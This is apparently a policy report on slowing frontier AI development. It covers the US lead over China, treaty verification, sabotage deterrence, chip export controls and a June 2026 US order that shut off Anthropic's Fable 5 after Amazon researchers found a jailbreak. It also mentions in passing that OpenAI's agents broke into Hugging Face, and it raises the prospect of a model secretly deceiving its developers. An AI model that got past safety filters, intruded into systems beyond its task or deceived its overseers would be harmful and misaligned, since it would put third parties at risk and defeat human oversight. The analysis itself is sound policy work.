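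The United States could also try to increase its lead before slowing down. Anthropic says that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In IFP's best case, the lead is more than two years. Both figures assume that governments and labs carry out nearly everything the two organisations recommend. Anthropic would also benefit from weaker rivals.

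### Why the estimate could be wrong

Chinese labs may need American models less than IFP thinks. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason but is not the main cause of Chinese progress. Brookings also cites genuine innovations in Chinese research papers. Moonshot had only about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, and Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results.

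IFP's estimate is consistent with Chinese labs having a lot of talent, since it implies that they could stay within about 13 months of the frontier without copying, using a sixteenth of the compute. Epoch AI also argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments, and that they copy good ideas from labs with less compute too. But if copying is worth only two months, Chinese labs would be 8.5 months behind without it. American labs could then slow down by that much before losing the lead, which is less than the year Amodei wants.

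Each doubling of Chinese compute relative to American compute would take 3.25 months off the 13-month lead, whether China gained chips or the United States cut its compute. China can't easily produce that increase at home. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese chips were improving but still faced major bottlenecks. These limits make sudden growth in Chinese compute unlikely over the next year or two, but less unlikely over a decade.

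Automated research is a greater threat to the estimate because labs that keep using it would gain on labs that stop. Epoch AI expects it to widen the lead of the labs with the most compute, but they would give up that gain if they stopped using AI for research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If American labs gave up such help and Chinese labs got it, the Chinese labs could progress at nearly twice the American speed and close a 13-month gap in about 13 months. They would first need a model good enough to provide the help, which they could build, copy or steal. A slowdown would therefore be most dangerous if it continued after Chinese labs had such a model, so its supporters should want it to end or to cover China by then.

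The measured lead might also be wrong. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on standard tests than in general use, which would make China look closer than it is. American officials also can't see what Chinese labs keep in-house. Forecasts can be wrong too. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted in April 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November, and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 145 when it came out in December.

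Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear threshold, any lead can seem too small. Congress could set a minimum lead, such as three months, and require a review if the lead fell below it. If copying still closed half the gap, a three-month minimum would allow about seven months of delay.

### Testing the estimate

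American labs began restricting distillation more tightly this autumn, which is already testing the estimate. If IFP is right and the restrictions hold, the gap should grow by several months over the next year or so. It may already be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months and that DeepSeek was struggling with the new restrictions. If Chinese labs do lose access to American outputs and the gap is still about seven months at the end of 2027, copying was probably worth much less than 6.5 months.

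The test is hard to interpret because Washington also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips, so those delays aren't evidence about distillation. ByteDance is a better comparison. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying would make it hard to surpass them. ByteDance has more money than most of its Chinese competitors, but it faces the same export controls. If it kept up with Alibaba and Moonshot for a year or more without breaking the ban, copying would look less important. If it fell behind them, IFP's estimate would look stronger.

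A Chinese lab could also disprove the idea that Chinese labs depend on American ones by repeatedly producing important new abilities before any American lab had released them. One such success might be luck, but several would mean that Chinese labs no longer needed someone to follow.

Once a slowdown had begun, officials could compare the actual lead with the estimated one, which is still about 3.5 months after six months of delay. One strong Chinese release would be weak evidence, since the gap is always narrowest on release day. But if the average over several releases were already close to zero, officials would know that Chinese labs were not slowing down alongside American ones, and they should stop adding to the delay.

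## Getting other countries to slow as well

On the estimates so far, American labs could be delayed by about 13 months before Chinese labs overtook them, so a slowdown of several years would be safe only if China slowed down too. The US government could try to achieve this by treaty, by threatening to sabotage a Chinese project that went too far, or by restricting the chips Chinese labs depend on.

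### What an agreement would have to settle

Rival countries that agree to slow down have to settle what they are limiting, what counts as a breach, how each side would detect one, and what would happen after it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty that tries to settle these questions. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable but keep existing services such as ChatGPT running.

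The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit.

A fixed limit on training operations becomes looser as training methods improve. If methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, in three years 10^24 operations will achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 achieve now. That larger figure is more than GPT-4 used. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. That ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a small team can develop a better method and write it down in a few lines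 of code.

A breach has to be something inspectors can establish without knowing anyone's intentions, such as an undeclared chip, a broken seal or a refused visit. Refusing a visit has to count because otherwise anyone cheating could avoid being caught by keeping inspectors out. Under MIRI's draft treaty, if the technical body decides that its methods can't show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

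The simplest penalty for a serious breach is for the other countries to resume their own AI development. This needs no court, but it deters cheating only if those countries can still catch up. MIRI's draft agreement also allows members to take protective action against a serious violator, up to disabling its hardware.

### What inspectors can see

Large data centres are the easiest part of a slowdown to monitor. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and satellite images can show the buildings, substations and cooling equipment needed for that load. The images show where computing power is, but not how many chips a building holds or what the chips are being used for.

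An accurate count of chips matters more when the limit is low. Suppose a country owns a million chips like the H100 and inspectors miss 5% of them. If the 50,000 hidden chips worked together, they would reach MIRI's limit in about 14 hours and repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 days. With a limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have about two months to find them. MIRI's limit would prevent much more, but it requires a nearly perfect count, which smuggling makes harder to get.

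Inspectors can help verify a chip's location by timing its replies. Their server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur and the chip were in Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The test fails if someone extracts the key, and a chip that never replies might be hidden, broken or switched off.

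Finding out what chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that nobody understands the dangers of AI well enough for a treaty to ban dangerous systems directly. It focuses instead on ways to verify that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first rule out machines too weak for such a run, including personal computers, and concentrate on the rest.

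One way to prevent training, which MIRI's draft would allow, is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange updates every few seconds. Over a one-gigabit link, a full set of updates for a two-terabyte model would take hours, while an answer to a customer would arrive almost instantly. But some newer training methods exchange updates hundreds of times less often. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model answering questions, so slow connections would interfere with it less.

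Inspectors could also check a training run that a lab had declared. In a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the lab saves copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they get the same result. Twenty such checks would have an 88% chance of catching at least one false stretch if 10% of the declared work were false, but only an 18% chance if 1% were. The checks would not reveal a run the lab hadn't declared. Inspectors would also need the training data and the weights, so they would probably have to work on a trusted computer inside the lab.

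| Check | What it can establish | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | In use | Misses small or disguised sites |
| Sales and factory records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Records exist, but no shared register | Smuggling, secret production |
| Signal timing | That a chip is near its declared location | Early commercial use | Shows nothing about chips that don't reply |
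| Inspections and seals | Chip counts and wiring | Possible now, but no agreement grants access | Exposes trade secrets |
| Repeating parts of a training run | That a lab described the run honestly | Proposal | Covers only declared runs |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether chips are training a model | Mostly proposals | Untested against a determined state |
| Security features inside chips | What software a chip has run | Partly available, not for treaties | Needs new chip designs |
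| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and banned research | Familiar from arms control | Staff may fear punishment |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others. One layer relies on features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, so two governments that trusted each other's inspectors could begin before the devices were ready.

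The two governments have little of that trust. An inspector who can count chips and trace cables may also notice how a rival lab arranges its training. The security measures in the SL5 draft are meant to keep such people out. Negotiators could limit inspectors to counting, sealing and taking measurements outside the rooms that hold weights. That would protect secrets better but reveal less about research.

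### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

The United States and China have so far discussed preventing accidents but not setting limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Such talks could give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

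After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would have a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. China published its account the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in" November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

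Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger problem than the harmless disagreement over names. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the hotline. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan wrote that the governments hadn't settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security. He said Beijing wanted equal treatment so that Washington couldn't define the term alone. He also described the hotline as a way to deal with collisions, not the race. His account is unofficial, but it fits the published texts, which don't limit either country's AI development.

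The hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. No US federal law requires such reports. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, so even an honest warning from Washington might have come too late to calm a crisis.

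On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

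It is unclear whether the formal exchange due in November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no public account shows that they met that day. The leaders' discussion in Shenzhen might satisfy the American promise of an exchange by November, but it was hardly the detailed work an incident channel needs. Trump and Xi should have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

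Chinese officials say they want more than a hotline. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi repeated the call for human control. But neither man offered to limit Chinese development or admit inspectors. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's interest in testing methods makes that a realistic subject, though a rule about release would still let labs keep building systems.

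Trump's position is a more immediate obstacle to a treaty. VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

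MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but they wrote it so that governments would have a plan if that changed. The same reasoning supports building and testing verification equipment now, which can be done without committing anyone to a limit. A government that waited for a disaster before starting this work might have to choose between an agreement it couldn't check and no agreement.

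### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way for rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that major powers would, if they could, sabotage any rival's attempt to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

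A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb the centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

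The threat deters only if a state can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. A dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one, whereas nuclear missiles leave no doubt about an attack. If each side carried out 20 harmless large runs a year and spies mistook 5% of them for a bid for dominance, each government would have, on average, one mistaken reason a year to attack the other. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND replied in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was unconvincing.

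Sabotage might also achieve less than its planners hoped. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or erase what researchers have learned. Better security also weakens the threat of sabotage, because a lab that could keep out the most capable spies would be harder to watch and disrupt. A government that relied on sabotage would therefore have a reason to want its rival's labs to remain insecure.

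Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states would consider sabotage if they feared permanent defeat. Governments therefore need to manage that danger, whether or not they favor the threat of sabotage as a strategy. The threat might discourage a country from suddenly trying to gain dominance, but it would do little to slow two countries advancing at a similar pace. Inspections would make it less dangerous by reducing false alarms.

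### Slowing down behind chip controls

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, favours a slowdown without waiting for China to agree. The United States would cut off the chips and model outputs that help Chinese labs keep up, then use the extra time to make its own systems safe. Other buyers could use the chips, because Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next.

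Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export controls shut his company out of the Chinese market, and that selling to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern that they will switch to Chinese chips is reasonable. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The switch will take time, because Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

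China gets American chips in several ways. This year, its companies bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, in some cases replacing Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's. The largest channel is renting, because the rules long barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but didn't bar those companies from using the same chips abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips like the H100, the group could have passed MIRI's treaty limit in about 12 days.

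Export controls on AI chips can be enforced. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere, but smugglers at least lost an easy route.

The controls also depend on allies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the Netherlands already blocks their sale to China. But the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insists that export controls are the Netherlands' decision and opposes an American bill that would tighten restrictions on the machines, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

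Beijing treats the export controls as hostile, so they may make an agreement harder to reach. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. Wang Zhiyuan wrote that the US trade representative had kept the controls off the agenda in September. That made it easier to start talking, but the two sides didn't discuss the policy China most wants changed. The United States might eventually have to offer some chips in return for inspections.

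### How firmly Washington has enforced the controls

American chip policy has changed direction several times in the past year. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or suppliers of China's military.

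By 11 May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to licensing records released on 19 November by Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nearly 880,000 H200s working together could repeat GPT-4's training in less than a day.

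None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing was partly responsible, since it had told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect its own chip industry. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing had wanted the chips, American licensing would have let a very large number through.

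The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company and major Nvidia customer, raises doubts about how the government handles suspected smuggling. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, when Megaspeed was already in the news.

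The rule on rented computing also came during the scandal. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that, from 19 November, shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The list leaves out Norway, where ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips. The rule's effect also depends on the exemption's conditions, because Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle, an American company. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models.

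Trump has been less consistent than a long slowdown would require. He reportedly put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit and suggested that Nvidia might sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department. A lab asked to give up part of its lead in return for strict controls would have reason to doubt they would last.

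Some members of Congress want to make chip restrictions harder to reverse by adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposals Lau and colleagues list include the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose revised text would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. They also include the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be able to verify their location. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support including chip restrictions in the bill. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening.

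A permanent ban on chip sales to China would prevent a president from trading chips for farm purchases or a friendlier summit. It would also prevent him from trading them for inspections, which may be the best thing to trade them for. Congress could make an exception by letting the president license sales to China only for sites that American inspectors can monitor, and by requiring the licences to end if China shuts the inspectors out.

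## Finding the legal power and the agency to act

Congress has clear authority over chip exports, but the government's power over the models trained on those chips is much less certain. The Trump administration tested that power in June 2026, when it used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models. The order lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

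On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops competing models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted after a 24-hour scramble, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

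On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement applied even to the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. But the letter gave no details of the problem, and officials had described their evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

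David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

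Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's examples could repeat its test on the other models. However, the test covered only those examples, so it couldn't rule out that the same technique would get more dangerous help from Fable on a harder target. The government never published an assessment of that possibility, and outsiders can't make one without Amazon's report.

The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding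 work. The company says that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, extremely strong.

Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer couldn't tell from that statement what it would have to do to avoid such an order or get one lifted.

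### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. The Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The regulations let it tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

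Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main difficulty, which is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer goes to France. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

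The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign lab extract much of a model's ability from its answers, so access amounts to a release. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished computer programs, even though an engineer can reconstruct their source code with enough work. Distillation is probably a more serious threat than that comparison suggests, since Anthropic itself accuses Chinese labs of doing it on an enormous scale. But it takes a huge number of exchanges, so limits on bulk use would be easier to justify than a ban on every foreign customer.

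Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's case more credit. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and they control some software for cyberattacks, so working attack code written by Fable might itself count as an export. To justify blocking every answer on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

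The order's geographical reach is also hard to defend. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

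Export law applies much more clearly to model weights, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology. The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. A new version could help protect labs from theft, since a company would need a licence before sending weights abroad or letting most foreign employees handle them. But it wouldn't stop an American spy. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and make it hard for labs to recruit abroad.

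Even if the June order was lawful, it was a poor way to stop foreign spies from getting dangerous help. The R Street Institute points out that the order did not prevent an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off customers the government had no objection to. The order also did not stop the company from training new models, though losing access to its best models may have slowed its foreign researchers for two weeks.

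One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The American company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond both export law and the president's emergency economic powers, which don't extend to "informational materials". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February.

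Legion dropped the suit once Fable was back, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore send another such letter, and the company that receives it will have no ruling to rely on. An administration could avoid a ruling indefinitely by lifting each order before a court decides the case, while still using the threat of a shutdown to win concessions.

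### The Pentagon's label and the fear of retaliation

Anthropic had already been in conflict with the administration for months. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks. But it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and when Anthropic wouldn't agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

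Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that it did not apply to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

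On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own work, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

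The same conduct produced opposite results largely because only one of the two laws specified an adversary. A legislature that gives officials power over AI companies has to define the grounds for using it narrowly in the law itself, because it can't count on judges to strike down an order whose motive they suspect. The majority's reading could also apply to any lab that trains its models to refuse something the Pentagon wants, which makes it riskier for a military supplier to put limits on its own products.

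It is less clear whether the June order was retaliation too. Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. On the other hand, the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, and the administration lifted the controls within three weeks. On 26 June, another developer said it was limiting the first release of its new models to a few partners at the government's request, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models. They never publicly explained why they gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of the other developer.

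### Abuse of power or a missing institution

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the episode as an example of arbitrary power. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance, that officials should act only where they have clear authority, and that like cases should be treated alike. Anthropic learned of the rule on the day it took effect. Frazier adds that if the danger was real, other labs with comparable models should also have received letters.

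This is a strong argument against the order, but not against all regulation, and Frazier himself asks Congress to pass a law on AI. The administration had spent a year and a half opposing binding rules, and only ten days before the order it issued a voluntary testing scheme that expressly ruled out licensing. Even without a statute, it pulled two models off the market.

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, therefore concludes that the country needs a standing agency with set procedures. Critics usually warn that companies would capture such an agency, making it serve the industry it was supposed to oversee. Rasser replies that this danger was worse without one, because a company with direct access to a cabinet secretary prompted the shutdown of another company's product, without independent validation or a public written record.

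He wants Congress to create a body that can evaluate models and a narrow legal power to act on what it finds. Without that power, officials would have to use export law again, and without the evaluator, they would issue more orders based on unchecked claims. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and companies could go to court.

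Officials would also have more choices than approving a model or removing it:

| What the review finds | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
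| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If this system had existed in June, the agency could have first tested Amazon's technique on older models. If it had got the same results as Anthropic, it would probably have ordered a patch, and Fable would have stayed online. If it had agreed with Sacks, it could have restricted the model for up to 30 days, longer than the actual shutdown, before giving its written decision. Rasser's procedure would make a needless shutdown less likely but wouldn't necessarily shorten a justified one.

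Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that the agency could finish this review in 72 hours because it would be checking one claim against results it already had from the earlier 30-day review. That should be enough time to check a jailbreak somebody can demonstrate, but no quick test could settle a claim that a model had secretly begun to deceive its developers.

To protect the agency from capture, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, restrict their moves to and from industry, and fund it from the federal budget instead of company fees. Several accredited evaluators would compete for the work. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings and undergo review by the Government Accountability Office, and it would close unless Congress renewed it.

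Some of these protections are stronger than others. Fixed terms help only if a president respects them, and Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 before their terms ended. Competing evaluators could make matters worse if developers chose among them, because the most lenient would get the most business. The agency should therefore assign evaluators itself. A renewal deadline lets Congress shut down a captured agency, but it also gives the industry a regular chance to weaken an effective one. Published findings and orders that expire automatically are more dependable, because they limit even an agency run by friends of the president or the industry.

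Brookings adds that Congress should hold export orders to the same standards as other AI rules. Otherwise, an administration that disliked the new agency's findings could ignore them and have the Commerce Department send another letter.

Rasser's agency would mainly control releases. It would not inspect a lab's defences against spies or restrict internal use of a model under review. Before it could protect weights or slow development, Congress would have to give it more powers, such as the right to inspect data centres or enforce a waiting period.

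### Who could do the work

CAISI is the obvious starting point. It has run more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. As of July, it had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic testing.

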